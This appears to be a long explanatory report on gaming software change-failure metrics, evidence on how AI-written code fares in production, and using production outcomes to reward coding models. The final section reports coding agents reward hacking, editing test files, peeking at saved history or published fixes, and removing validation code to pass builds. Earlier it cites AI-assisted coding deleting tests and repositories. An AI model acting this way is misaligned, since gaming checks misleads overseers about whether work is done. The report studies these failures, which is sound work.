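| Not declaring four incidents, where only declared ones count | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | Alerts and chat threads with no incident record | Rollbacks and unplanned deployments with no matching incident |
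| Raising the bar for "degraded" so that three slowdowns no longer count | 6 ÷ 100 = 6% | An edited definition, or many problems rated just below the bar | Minutes of slow or failed service, at a fixed threshold |
| Putting three fixes into planned releases, where a script finds failures by their repairs | 6 ÷ 97 = 6.2% | Planned releases that rewrite lines only a few days old | Time from the first failed payment to the repair |
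| Ending two failures by switching off a flag | 7 ÷ 98 = 7.1% | Entries in the flag tool's log | Flags switched off within a week of going on |
| Adding 80 trivial deployments | 9 ÷ 180 = 5% | Tiny, similar releases, perhaps bunched at the end of the month | Number of failures per month |
| Leaving two bad changes in place until the window closes | 7 ÷ 100 = 7% | A burst of reverts just after the deadline | The rate under a longer window |
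| Postponing risky work and shipping routine changes instead | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | Tickets for difficult work that keep moving to the next month | Failure rate for each kind of work |

The easiest way to game these metrics is probably not to declare an incident, and engineers have reasons to do this even without a target. According to the incident-management consultancy Great Circle (2026), declaring an incident takes colleagues away from their work, triggers mandatory paperwork and meetings, and earns no credit in a performance review. Staff at one company it assessed estimated that they captured only 75–80% of their incidents. At that rate, the shop's nine failures would show up as about seven even if nobody gamed the metric. In a second article, Great Circle (2026) argues that a target for fewer incidents makes underreporting worse, because engineers go back to handling marginal cases quietly.

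Engineers can also declare an incident but give it a low severity. *Don't count your incidents, make your incidents count*, an essay from the software company incident.io, describes engineers who spent part of an incident arguing for "minor" over "major" to avoid triggering a company target. Grafana Labs mentions people lowering the severity or handling the problem outside public channels. Suppose a company counts only severity levels 1 and 2. If level 2 incidents fall from 12 to 5 after it sets a target, while level 3 incidents rise from 20 to 27, the company should reread the level 3 reports to check whether some belonged in level 2.

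*DORA change failure rate* (Koponen, 2022) points out that a team can always lower its change failure rate by choosing a laxer definition of degraded service. A new definition may be an honest correction, for example if the old one counted half-second delays that no customer noticed. In either case, recalculating the earlier months under the new definition removes the false improvement.

Moving a fix into a planned release isn't always gaming. DORA counts only failures that need immediate intervention, so a team that leaves a misplaced logo until Thursday's release can reasonably exclude it. But if the team leaves failing payments until Thursday, it is protecting its rate while customers wait for a fix they need immediately.

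Switching off a feature flag is often the best repair available, and nobody should avoid it, but a script that reads only the deployment history misses failures repaired this way. Counting flags that someone switches off soon after switching them on catches most of them, although a person has to remove planned experiments from the count.

#### Padding and splitting

The best-known case of padding comes from Hacktoberfest, an annual event that encourages people to contribute to open-source software. In 2020 its organisers offered a T-shirt for four pull requests. According to Signadot, a software vendor, projects received thousands of frivolous pull requests after videos described the offer as an easy way to get a free shirt.

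Splitting releases is harder to judge than padding, because DORA recommends small changes. A split is useful if the team can test, release and undo each part separately. If all the parts go out in the same hour and none works without the others, the team has only increased the number of deployments in the denominator of the change failure rate.

Teams can also game Microsoft's ratio of completed pull requests to incidents, so it needs the same checks as the change failure rate. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) calls the measure two-sided because a low value can mean either too many incidents or too little work. A team with 180 pull requests and nine incidents has a ratio of 20. It could double that to 40 by splitting every pull request in two, or raise it by declaring only some of its incidents.

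#### Waiting and avoiding

Delaying a revert until the observation window closes may be the most harmful method on the list, because the team knowingly leaves a fault in production. Reverts normally become less common as changes get older. Suppose a company with a 28-day window usually sees ten reverts in the fourth week after deployment and eight in the fifth. If those figures become two and sixteen, somebody is probably delaying reverts until the window has closed.

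Meta's RADAR automatically reviews and lands low-risk diffs, including some from an AI agent that follows prepared prompts called runbooks. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a runbook qualifies only if its last 60 days include no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. An engineer who wants to keep a runbook eligible therefore has a reason to correct a bad diff with another diff instead of reverting it, though Adams and colleagues don't report anyone doing this. Meta also blocks some runbooks permanently after an incident, so waiting 60 days doesn't make those eligible again.

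The last row of the table depends on the mix of work. Suppose 75 of the shop's 100 deployments are routine and three of them fail (4%), while 25 involve the fragile checkout code and six of them fail (24%). If the team ships 100 routine changes instead, it can expect four failures. Its overall rate drops from 9% to 4%, but the team is no better at either kind of work, and the checkout code still needs rewriting.

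The same arithmetic affects comparisons that nobody has gamed. Adams and colleagues report that diffs reviewed by RADAR have a third the revert rate and a fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs. RADAR selects diffs that look safe, so some of that gap would exist even if its reviews caught nothing. Adams and colleagues say the comparison isn't a causal estimate.

### Lowering the risk score without lowering the risk

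A high risk score also gives a developer a number to lower. Abreu and colleagues write that a developer with a gated diff must have it reviewed and modified "to reduce its risk score" before landing it, wait for the freeze to end, or get an exception. Liu and colleagues published a screenshot of the recommended actions for one flagged diff: write a fuller test plan (the existing one was two characters long), make smaller changes, and have two reviewers approve the diff. All three are good advice, but a developer can follow each of them without making the change safer.

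At Meta, a test plan lists the commands a developer ran to check a change. At the shop, a developer who planned and ran a test payment with a card for every expiry month would have found the December fault. She could instead have written three sentences claiming that she had tested everything carefully. Meta's language model reads the text of the plan, so the wording alone might lower the score. A reviewer can compare the plan with the build server's records to see whether the tests ran, and then check whether they exercised the changed lines.

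Smaller changes are easier to review and undo, but splitting a change can also get risky code past a threshold. Suppose the scores were true probabilities and Meta held back every diff with more than a 2% chance of causing an incident. A diff with a 4% chance would be held back, but if its author split it into four diffs with a 1% chance each, all four would pass. Together they would still have a 3.9% chance of causing at least one incident (1 − 0.99⁴). Reviewers can detect this by looking for related diffs that one author landed close together, each just under the threshold, and scoring them as a single change.

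Fixed size limits have the same weakness. TechTarget's *Google's DORA DevOps report warns against metrics misuse* (2023) describes a rule at Cobre, a Colombian payments company, that automatically blocks any pull request that changes more than 20 files. A developer who has changed 24 files can either divide the work sensibly or get past the rule by splitting it arbitrarily into two pull requests of 12 files each.

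A second reviewer lowers the risk by finding faults that the first one missed. Meta's randomised trial found signs that an extra expert reviewer helps, but it didn't measure incidents. If the author picks a friend who approves 400 lines within 20 seconds, the extra approval is worthless. Approval times and the number of faults found in review can help distinguish real reviews from token ones.

The older regression model could be gamed in additional ways, because it relies on the files' history and the author's experience. In principle, a developer could copy risky code into a new folder with a clean record, or ask a more experienced colleague to submit the diff. Nobody appears to have documented either trick at Meta.

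A company can test whether its advice works by tracking the diffs that authors revised after a warning. Suppose 5,000 diffs have revised scores at which one diff in 500 normally causes an incident. If the revisions made the diffs as safe as their new scores imply, they should cause about ten incidents. If they cause 30, many of the revisions lowered the score without lowering the risk to match. Liu and colleagues say they haven't yet measured whether highlighting risky code reduces later incidents.

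### How good the evidence of gaming is

Houck and colleagues describe the best-documented case of gaming, an experiment on onboarding rather than failures. A Microsoft organisation with about 4,000 developers deliberately gamed its measure of how soon new hires complete their first pull request by making that first one trivial. The measure improved by 30%. Over the next 12 months, these new hires also completed 23% more pull requests than a control group. According to interviews, the trivial task had made them set up their computers and learn the team's tools.

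Houck and colleagues conclude that a company should choose metrics for which gaming is itself an improvement. The experiment only partly supports this, because the long-term benefit is a count of pull requests, which they elsewhere call a measure of activity and not of value, and they don't explain how the organisation formed the two groups. The conclusion also doesn't apply to failure rates, because nobody learns anything when a team hides an incident.

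Hacktoberfest is good evidence that people will pad a count for a small reward, but the participants were strangers with no stake in the software. A team that pads its own release log has to work with the clutter afterwards, which gives it a reason not to.

The evidence that teams game failure rates and incident counts is almost entirely testimony. Some of it comes from Great Circle, incident.io and Grafana Labs. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, also say that raw incident counts and average recovery times create perverse incentives. Finster heard of directors comparing teams by their DORA metrics, and of teams spending two days a month collecting the figures. His reports are evidence of misuse and wasted time, but not of false figures. There seems to be no published study of how often teams distort a change failure rate, or by how much.

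These accounts agree and describe specific behaviour, so dismissing them would be unreasonable. But several come from companies that sell incident software or advice, and a writer is more likely to remember an engineer who argued about severity than the many who didn't. The evidence on security incidents is similarly limited. *Security Incident Recognition and Reporting (SIRR)* (2017) says only that researchers "have speculated" that many go undetected or unreported. A host of DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) claims that every technical metric is gamed, which goes well beyond the evidence.

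A fall in the numbers doesn't prove that a team is gaming them. They can also rise without performance getting worse. Great Circle says that incident counts usually go up in the first months after a company improves its incident process, because people become more willing to declare incidents.

### Should a company set targets at all?

DORA advises against making its metrics into goals. Harvey says that ordering every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year, for example, makes teams more likely to game the metrics. He recommends using several metrics that are in some tension with each other, and making development, operations and release teams share responsibility for all of them. DORA warned in its 2023 report, as quoted by TechTarget, that "fixating on performance metrics can lead to ineffective behaviors."

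TechBeacon reports that more and more companies are adopting "improve DORA metrics" as a formal objective. Finster thinks the objective should instead be a business outcome, with metrics chosen to fit it.

Harvey also told TechTarget that leaders should celebrate the most improved teams instead of the fastest. This is fairer to a team with a difficult application, but teams can also game improvement. A team that counts every small fault in January and only outages in December may well appear the most improved just because it changed what it counts.

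The best case for setting a target comes from the messaging company Slack. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that 73% of its customer-facing incidents came from its own changes, especially code deployments. In 2023 the company set goals for its most important services: automatic detection and repair of a bad deployment within ten minutes, manual repair within 20 minutes, and detection before the deployment reached 10% of the servers. It judged the programme as a whole by a separate measure, the hours of customer impact from serious incidents triggered by changes, and adjusted its target for that measure over time. By January 2025 those hours had fallen 90% from their peak between February and April 2024.

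Slack's target resists several of the methods in the table. Trivial deployments don't reduce hours of impact, and switching off a flag does so only if it ends the problem sooner. The weak point is severity, because Slack counts all high-severity incidents but only "selected" medium-severity ones, so somebody has to decide which of those hurt customers enough. As a check on these decisions, Slack compares the metric with what its leaders hear directly from customers.

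The 90% fall is measured from the worst quarter, so part of it might have happened anyway. Still, Slack saw the largest improvement after it introduced automatic rollbacks, which plausibly shorten outages. Slack also sets company-wide goals for the number of days each quarter that the service meets its availability target. A bad day can count against that goal even if nobody declares an incident.

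Other supporters of targets limit them in time or scope. The software engineer Jacob Kaplan-Moss advises measuring for several quarters before setting any target, if a team sets one at all. Great Circle would set time targets only for steps that are much the same in every incident, such as answering an alert. It compares this to fire departments, which have targets for leaving the station and reaching the fire but not for putting it out. It warns that a target for total recovery time leads people to close incidents early.

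Change failure rate is a poor target because a team can lower it in many ways without helping anyone. A target based on harm to customers is easier to defend, especially if the data comes from monitoring rather than from people whose bonuses depend on it.

### Auditing the metric

An audit compares the metric with records that the team didn't create for it. Someone without a stake in the result should run it once a quarter, after the observation window has closed:

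1. Write down the definition of a failure and the length of the window before looking at any records.
2. List every rollback, unplanned deployment, flag switched off early and customer complaint about something not working. Match each one to the deployment that may have caused it, so that a failure with three traces counts once. Set aside the records that match no deployment, such as complaints about a power cut.
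3. Draw a random sample of the matched deployments, and another of deployments that left no trace.
4. Ask two engineers from other teams whether each sampled deployment was a failure under the written definition. Don't tell them whether the metric counted it.
5. Count the failures that the metric missed and record the reason for each.

Suppose the shop made 300 deployments in a quarter and reported 15 failures, a rate of 5%. In the records, 60 deployments look suspect, and the auditors check 30 of them. They find 12 real failures, including five that the shop hadn't reported. If the other 30 are similar, there were about 24 failures among the 60, which makes the rate 8%. Allowing for chance in the sample, there could have been about 17 to 32 failures, a rate of 6% to 11%, which is still above the reported 5%.

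The deployments without a trace are harder to check. If the auditors examine 30 of the remaining 240 and find no failures, up to about one in ten of the 240 could still have failed. Customer complaints won't reveal all of these failures. *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (2011) lists three kinds of defect that customers tend not to report: minor ones with an obvious workaround, ones that disappear after a restart, and known ones that the vendor failed to fix last time. The shop's own data, such as the number of payments that customers start but don't complete, can reveal some of these.

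If five of 12 failures are missing from the count, that doesn't prove anyone cheated. Great Circle's estimate suggests that a company may miss a fifth or a quarter of its incidents through ordinary reluctance to declare them. The reasons recorded in step 5 are more informative than the number missed. If a script missed five flags, it needs improving, but a conversation about the bonus is needed if engineers discussed five outages in a private chat and never declared them. Running the first audit before setting a target provides a baseline. If the share of missed failures then rises over several quarters, the target is a likely cause.

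## How AI-authored changes have fared in production

Suppose the online shop gives its payment page to a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. Before giving it more work, the managers would want to know whether its changes fail more often than similar changes by their own developers. None of the main studies measures exactly that. DORA's surveys link heavier AI use to less stable delivery. Researchers who count reverts get mixed results across agents, and Meta reports very few incidents among changes that it lands without human review. The researchers counted different things, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

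### DORA's surveys

DORA estimated in 2024 that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. Instability combines the change failure rate and the rework rate, so the 7.2% doesn't translate exactly into either. If it applied to a failure rate of 9%, the new rate would be about 9.6%. A team with 100 deployments a month wouldn't notice that difference in its own figures, though a large survey could detect it.

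In the 2025 survey, heavier AI users reported faster delivery, reversing the 2024 result, but they still reported more instability. RedMonk quotes the report's finding that AI adoption "is currently associated with increasing instability". The 2025 chart shows effects in standardised units, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 percentages. Its scale ends at about 0.2, which is usually considered a small effect.

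The survey measured AI adoption with three questions about the previous three months: how much respondents relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem. The researchers wanted a measure that applied to any job, so a manager who uses AI all day for meeting notes can score as high as a programmer, and the measure doesn't record whether AI wrote the code that failed.

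In June and July 2025, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in "agent mode", where it makes changes without direct oversight. Chat and code completion were much more common. The survey is therefore decent evidence that delivery was less stable where people relied more on AI, but weak evidence about changes that an agent wrote from start to finish.

Respondents' opinion of AI was much better. Of those asked about code quality, 59% said AI had improved it and 10% said AI had made it worse. Both results could be right if the code is better but teams ship more of it than they can safely handle. People can also misjudge the effect of a tool they like. DORA cites a study by the research organisation METR in which developers believed AI had made them 20% more efficient when it had slowed them down by 19%.

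Harvey, who leads DORA, expects the instability to be temporary. He told TechTarget that it was "no surprise" to see throughput rise before instability falls, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. That is plausible, but two annual surveys can't show whether instability will fall.

In his foreword to the 2025 report, Gene Kim writes that he and his co-author Steve Yegge have seen AI-assisted coding lead to outages and to the deletion of tests and even code repositories. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such cases without knowing how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble. It is also hard to attribute an outage to AI when other causes may have contributed. For example, if an agent had written the shop's faulty expiry check, a reviewer would still have approved it and the test card would still have expired in June.

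Build records are more objective than opinions, but they cover a stage before production. CircleCI, which runs builds and tests for software teams, reported a 70.8% success rate for builds on main branches (the shared code bases) in its early 2026 report, and the rate had recovered by its third-quarter report. A failed build can mean that more bad code is being merged, but it can also stop that code from reaching customers, so the change failure rate can stay steady even when the build success rate is low.

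### Reverts in public repositories

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 pull requests in public GitHub projects for 90 days after they were merged. The pull requests came from people and five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the study covers old versions of the agents.

The revert rate for human pull requests was 11.5%. Codex's rate was about half that, at 6.1%, and Devin's was higher, at 14.5%. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate, but could still differ from it. The comparison included only 267 Claude Code pull requests, so their odds of being reverted could have been anywhere from 40% below the human odds to 36% above them.

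A single revert rate for "AI code" would be misleading here because it would mostly reflect Codex, which wrote about three-quarters of the agents' pull requests in this comparison. The agents' combined revert rate is about 7.7% with Codex included, well below the human rate, and about 13% without it, slightly above the human rate.

Codex's pull requests came from different projects as well as a different vendor, so the projects could explain some of the difference that Kraishan attributes to the vendor. The human baseline covers 810 repositories, in which all five agents together opened 9,750 pull requests. The revert comparison includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of those came from projects with no human baseline. If some of these are small projects where one developer merges everything and rarely does a formal revert, Codex would look better for reasons unrelated to its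 code.

Kraishan's method for identifying reverts adds more uncertainty. He looked at later commits to the file that each pull request changed most and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. In a busy file, a flagged commit may have undone somebody else's change, which could help explain why even the human rate is as high as 11.5%. However, such misattributed reverts don't explain Codex's advantage, because its files had slightly more follow-up commits than the humans' files.

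*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that people may also use Codex more often for well-defined or less complex tasks. The type of task affects whether a project accepts an agent's work. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

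Those broad categories don't explain the gap between Codex and Devin, though. Ehsani and colleagues found that documentation made up about 12% of Codex's pull requests and 13% of Devin's, and that Codex did proportionally more work on new features. Codex's tasks could still be easier within each category, since a "new feature" can be an extra button or a new payment system.

A revert rate covers only code that passed review. Ehsani and colleagues examined 562 rejected agent pull requests and found that 99 had failed automated builds or tests. An agent can make many mistakes and still have a low revert rate if reviewers reject most of its bad changes, but this takes more of the reviewers' time.

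### Follow-up fixes

Revert counts leave out faults that a team repairs with new code. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for these repairs in the same public data set as Kraishan. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for a bug fix that changed at least one of the same files. They found a candidate for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. Human annotators and a language model then checked whether each candidate corrected a fault that the earlier change had introduced, and found such a fix for only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests.

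About four-fifths of the pull requests with a candidate fix had no verified fix. A company that counted every later bug fix in the same file as a failure would therefore greatly overstate its failure rate.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over a shorter period that covered both groups. Verified fixes followed 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The agents' changes needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests than the humans' did.

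The real gap may be smaller. The researchers could find a fix only if it was in their data set, and Kraishan describes the human pull requests there as a sample, so they would have missed any human-written fix outside it. Because people wrote 89% of the verified fixes to human changes but only 27% of the fixes to agent changes, missing human-written fixes would make the human changes look better than they are.

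The two studies also rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest rate of follow-up fixes, so its ranking among these agents depends on which metric a company uses. This may be because its users correct faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The exact order of the agents is uncertain because the samples overlap but aren't identical, and the last column includes only 63 pull requests from Claude Code.

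In about 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote the fix. A developer who would once have reverted a bad change, because finding the error would take an afternoon, can now fix forward in a few minutes by asking the agent to correct it. If that becomes common, revert rates will fall even if the agents' code is no better.

Some faults will only appear after both observation windows have ended. Kraishan scanned the added code for patterns that often indicate security problems, such as passwords written directly into a program. He found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. This is only weak evidence that agents introduce fewer security flaws, because a pattern isn't a confirmed flaw.

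### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-term evidence from a single company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

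The company reviewed this extra code less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review tools covered about 84% of pull requests by the end. If AI-written code were much worse than human code, one would expect reverts to jump under these conditions.

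In one study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI didn't revert a larger share of changes than before. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they warn that revert counts don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

A steady revert share still means more reverts in total when the number of pull requests grows. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers. Even if the revert share fell by a fifth, the company would have had about two and a half times as many reverts as in early 2025.

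Rapid growth in pull requests also makes the revert share look lower than it is. Suppose the number of pull requests grows by 10% each month and developers revert bad changes a month after merging them. This month's reverts then come from last month's smaller batch but are divided by this month's larger one, which alone would lower the share by about 9%.

In the paper's data, pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the mandate. This means that AI wrote few of the reverts, presumably because a developer can usually undo a change with a button or a single command. It doesn't show that developers reverted AI-written code less often.

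The figures for bug fixes are more worrying. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, each developer's total output had grown 1.8-fold, but bug-fix pull requests had grown 2.6-fold and reverts only 1.4-fold. Developers may have been repairing more faults in new AI-written code, and doing it by fixing forward. They could also have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, which would be an improvement. The researchers had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. They did check whether an author was more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored change, and found no significant difference. That is a little reassuring, but the check would miss a fault that took three weeks to appear or that a colleague repaired.

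The type of work may have changed too. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only about 12% in older ones. If the older repositories contain the company's most fragile code, most of the extra changes went into newer code that they were less likely to break.

### Changes that Meta lands without human review

Meta lets some code changes, or diffs, land without human review. According to Adams and colleagues, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and coding agents were responsible for more than 80% of the increase. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta built RADAR to take the safest diffs out of the human review queue. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720.

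Suppose an AI agent following one of Meta's runbooks produces a diff that deletes unused code. The diff has to pass these steps:

1. **The runbook's record.** The runbook needs a clean 60-day record, with no incidents and few reverts or rejections, based on a minimum number of landed diffs. A daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 diffs, stops one runbook from flooding the system.
2. **Fixed rules.** The diff can't touch open-source code, code covered by American financial reporting law, or code that requires additional reviews.
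3. **The Diff Risk Score.** A runbook that Meta has specifically approved can land diffs from the safest half of the ranking. Other runbooks are limited to the safest 20%.
4. **Review by a language model.** The model reads the changed code and looks for safe kinds of change, such as new tests, documentation or the removal of unused code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and any sign of risk sends the diff to a human.
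5. **A delay before landing.** A human reviewer can still reject the diff during this time.

The 60-day record applies only to runbooks. RADAR also reviews diffs written by people, normally only those in the safest 5%, and some of these land before a person reviews them. Simple scripted changes, such as reordering imports in every file, can skip both the risk score and the language model once Meta has approved the script.

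RADAR's figures cover a mixture of human, AI and scripted changes that Meta chose because they looked safe, so they aren't failure rates for AI-written code.

### Testing RADAR's figures

RADAR's diffs had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other diffs, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At the 0.17% incident rate in Meta's 2023 test data, 535,290 diffs would cause about 910 incidents, compared with about 18 at a fiftieth of that rate. Meta doesn't publish the actual counts.

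But selection can explain much of the gap. In the 2023 data, the safest half of diffs caused 35 of the 305 SEVs (11.5%), so its incident rate was about one-eighth of the other half's. If Meta had landed the safest half without any review, and skipping review had not changed that half's incident rate, it could still have reported a large gap.

The other steps would have to lower the rate by another factor of six or seven to get from an eighth to a fiftieth. Some of that reduction is probably also selection, because changes to comments, formatting and tests rarely bring down a website. The language model may also provide real protection, if it spots faults and sends those diffs to a person. Adams and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

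A better risk score would increase the effect of selection. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that catches 60% of incident-causing diffs by flagging 10% of all diffs, while the best model in the 2024 study caught 42%. If the current score is as good as their example, the safest half of diffs probably causes fewer than 11.5% of incidents. But one of Meta's organisations effectively turns the score off for diffs written by bots and relies on the language model instead, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

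The rates are also based on all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, and it landed only 62% of those. Some of the others may have landed after human review, but any that never landed couldn't have caused an incident. Even if none of them landed, the incident rate per landed diff would be about 1.6 times as high, which would still be low, at about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs.

Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random, so Adams and colleagues don't call their comparison causal. But they conclude that Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% "without degrading safety". Readers can't check this claim because the paper gives only the overall figures of one third and one fiftieth, without separate rates for before and after the change.

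According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined all the incidents and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that human review wouldn't have caught them. If so, this finding is more relevant to the decision to skip review than the comparison with other diffs. However, experts who already know how an incident happened may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

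Meta could answer the question properly with an experiment that sends a random half of RADAR-approved diffs to a human reviewer as well, then compares the incident rates of the two halves. If the incident rate is a fiftieth of 0.17%, Meta would need about 700,000 diffs in each half to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. At RADAR's peak volume and its 60% approval rate, that would take about three months, and people would have to review 700,000 diffs, which is work Meta built RADAR to avoid. Reverts are probably more common than incidents, so an experiment that compared reverts could be smaller.

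The 60-day rule is weaker than it sounds, because incidents are so rare. If each diff has a 0.17% chance of causing an incident, the chance that 500 diffs cause none is 0.9983⁵⁰⁰, or 43%. A completely average runbook would therefore often have a clean record through luck:

| The runbook's true incident rate | Clean after 100 diffs | Clean after 500 diffs | Clean after 2,000 diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
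| 0.017% (a tenth of the base rate) | 98% | 92% | 71% |
| 0.17% (the base rate) | 84% | 43% | 3% |
| 0.34% (twice the base rate) | 71% | 18% | 0.1% |

A clean record after 100 diffs is almost no evidence that a runbook is safe, since even one twice as dangerous as average would have a 71% chance of passing. An average runbook's chance of passing falls below 5% only after about 1,760 diffs, so a clean record after 2,000 is good evidence that a runbook is safer than average. Adams and colleagues say the minimum number of diffs is meant to "establish statistical confidence", but they don't give the number.

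At the time of the study, all of Meta's runbooks landed about 3,000 diffs a week, or roughly 26,000 in 60 days. If 50 runbooks shared these equally, each would have landed about 500. Many runbooks do routine jobs such as deleting unused code and are probably safer than average, but the incident record alone wouldn't prove that they are.

The limits on reverts and rejections are more useful. If developers normally revert 2% of diffs, for example, an average runbook would have about ten reverts after 500 diffs, so a runbook with only one stands out. Meta could also leave out diffs from the last week or two, which have had little time to fail, or require a longer history from runbooks with few diffs.

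### How instability can rise while revert rates stay flat

DORA's respondents report more instability with AI, while the company that doubled its output saw no rise in its revert rate. The difference in units alone could explain this, because DORA asks mainly about deployments and He and colleagues counted pull requests. Suppose each change a team makes has a 1.5% chance of breaking production, and each deployment carries seven changes. About 10% of deployments will fail. If the team uses AI to write twice as many changes and keeps its release schedule, each deployment carries 14 changes and about 19% of deployments fail. The team would correctly tell DORA that its deployments have become less stable, even though the share of bad changes is the same. The effect is smaller if the team also deploys more often, and it disappears if every deployment stays at seven changes.

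Fixing forward has a similar effect, because it doesn't add to the revert count but can raise a team's answers to both of DORA's instability questions.

Giving agents easier tasks can make them look safe without making the company's deployments any safer. In the shop described earlier, routine changes fail 4% of the time and checkout changes fail 24% of the time. If an agent takes over all the routine work and does it as well as the developers did, its failure rate will be 4%, the developers' will be 24%, and the shop's overall rate will stay at 9%. A manager who compared the two groups might give the agent the checkout code as well, but these figures are no reason to do so.

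Higher volume may also affect survey answers. An engineer who used to handle three failures a month and now handles six may well estimate a higher failure rate, even if deployments have doubled too.

Some companies may accept more failures because repairs now take less work. DORA suggests a "form of risk compensation" in which a good internal platform makes recovery fast and easy, so performance rises despite greater instability. A similar trade could make sense with AI if failures are short and customers don't lose much, but the studies of reverts don't measure how long customers were affected.

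Better tools could also explain part of the difference between the results. DORA surveyed people in mid-2025, when most of them had never used an agent, while the company in He and colleagues' study relied on much newer tools by April 2026. But that company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, which could also have affected its results.

The shop could test some of these explanations with its own records. It would need to label each change with who or what wrote it, sort the changes by difficulty before anyone knows how they turn out, and trace failures and follow-up fixes as well as reverts. If the agent's changes fail no more often than developers' changes of the same difficulty, but more deployments fail than before, the shop is probably putting too many changes into each release.

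## Using failures and rollbacks as reward for a coding model

The records that would let the shop compare its agent with its developers could also provide the reward for training the agent.

### The case for production outcomes

Training normally rewards coding models for passing automated tests. The shop's faulty expiry check passed its tests because the test card expires in June, so a model that wrote it would have received the full reward, and training would have made the same mistake more likely. A reward based on results in production could have penalised the change, because one payment in twelve failed.

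A model can also learn to pass tests without doing the work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its developers added defences, agents looked in the project's saved history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the published fix in 1.9%.

Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues at LinkedIn trained a model to repair broken builds, rewarding it when the build succeeded (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, 2025). After 1,000 training steps, it repaired 24% of the test problems, up from 17%. When they extended training to 3,000 steps, the success rate rose to 65%, but the model achieved this by removing validation code. The researchers had switched off the language model that normally checks for this and relied on manual spot checks.

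Another approach, SWE-RL, rewards a model for writing code similar to the known correct fix, according to *Cadence* (2026). But Zhu and colleagues point out that similarity to a human fix is only weakly related to whether the code works. For example, the shop's faulty check might differ from a correct one by a single character.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that tests and real use diverge. The team trained "critics", models that score an agent's work, on 38,000 real conversations between developers and a coding agent. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks with unit tests were no better than chance at predicting whether developers would merge the agent's work (an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is chance) or keep its code (0.45). The best critic trained on real outcomes reached 0.69, which is still weak.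 These outcomes also stop at the merge, so they would miss a failure like the December fault, which the shop's reviewer merged.

### The simplest reward

Suppose the model earns +1 for every merged change and loses C points if engineers attribute an incident to that change within the observation window. If the chance of an incident is p, the expected reward for a merged change is:

1 − C × p

C sets how much risk the company will tolerate. With C = 100, the average reward is positive whenever p is below 1%. This is fairly lenient, because even a change with five times Meta's base rate of 0.17% would earn a positive reward on average. To discourage changes with more than twice the base rate, C would have to be about 294.

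The company must also decide which event triggers the penalty. If rollbacks triggered it, rolling back version 42 would also penalise six harmless changes, while a faulty change disabled with a feature flag would go unpenalised. Incidents are closer to the harm the company wants to prevent, but someone has to trace each one to the change that caused it.

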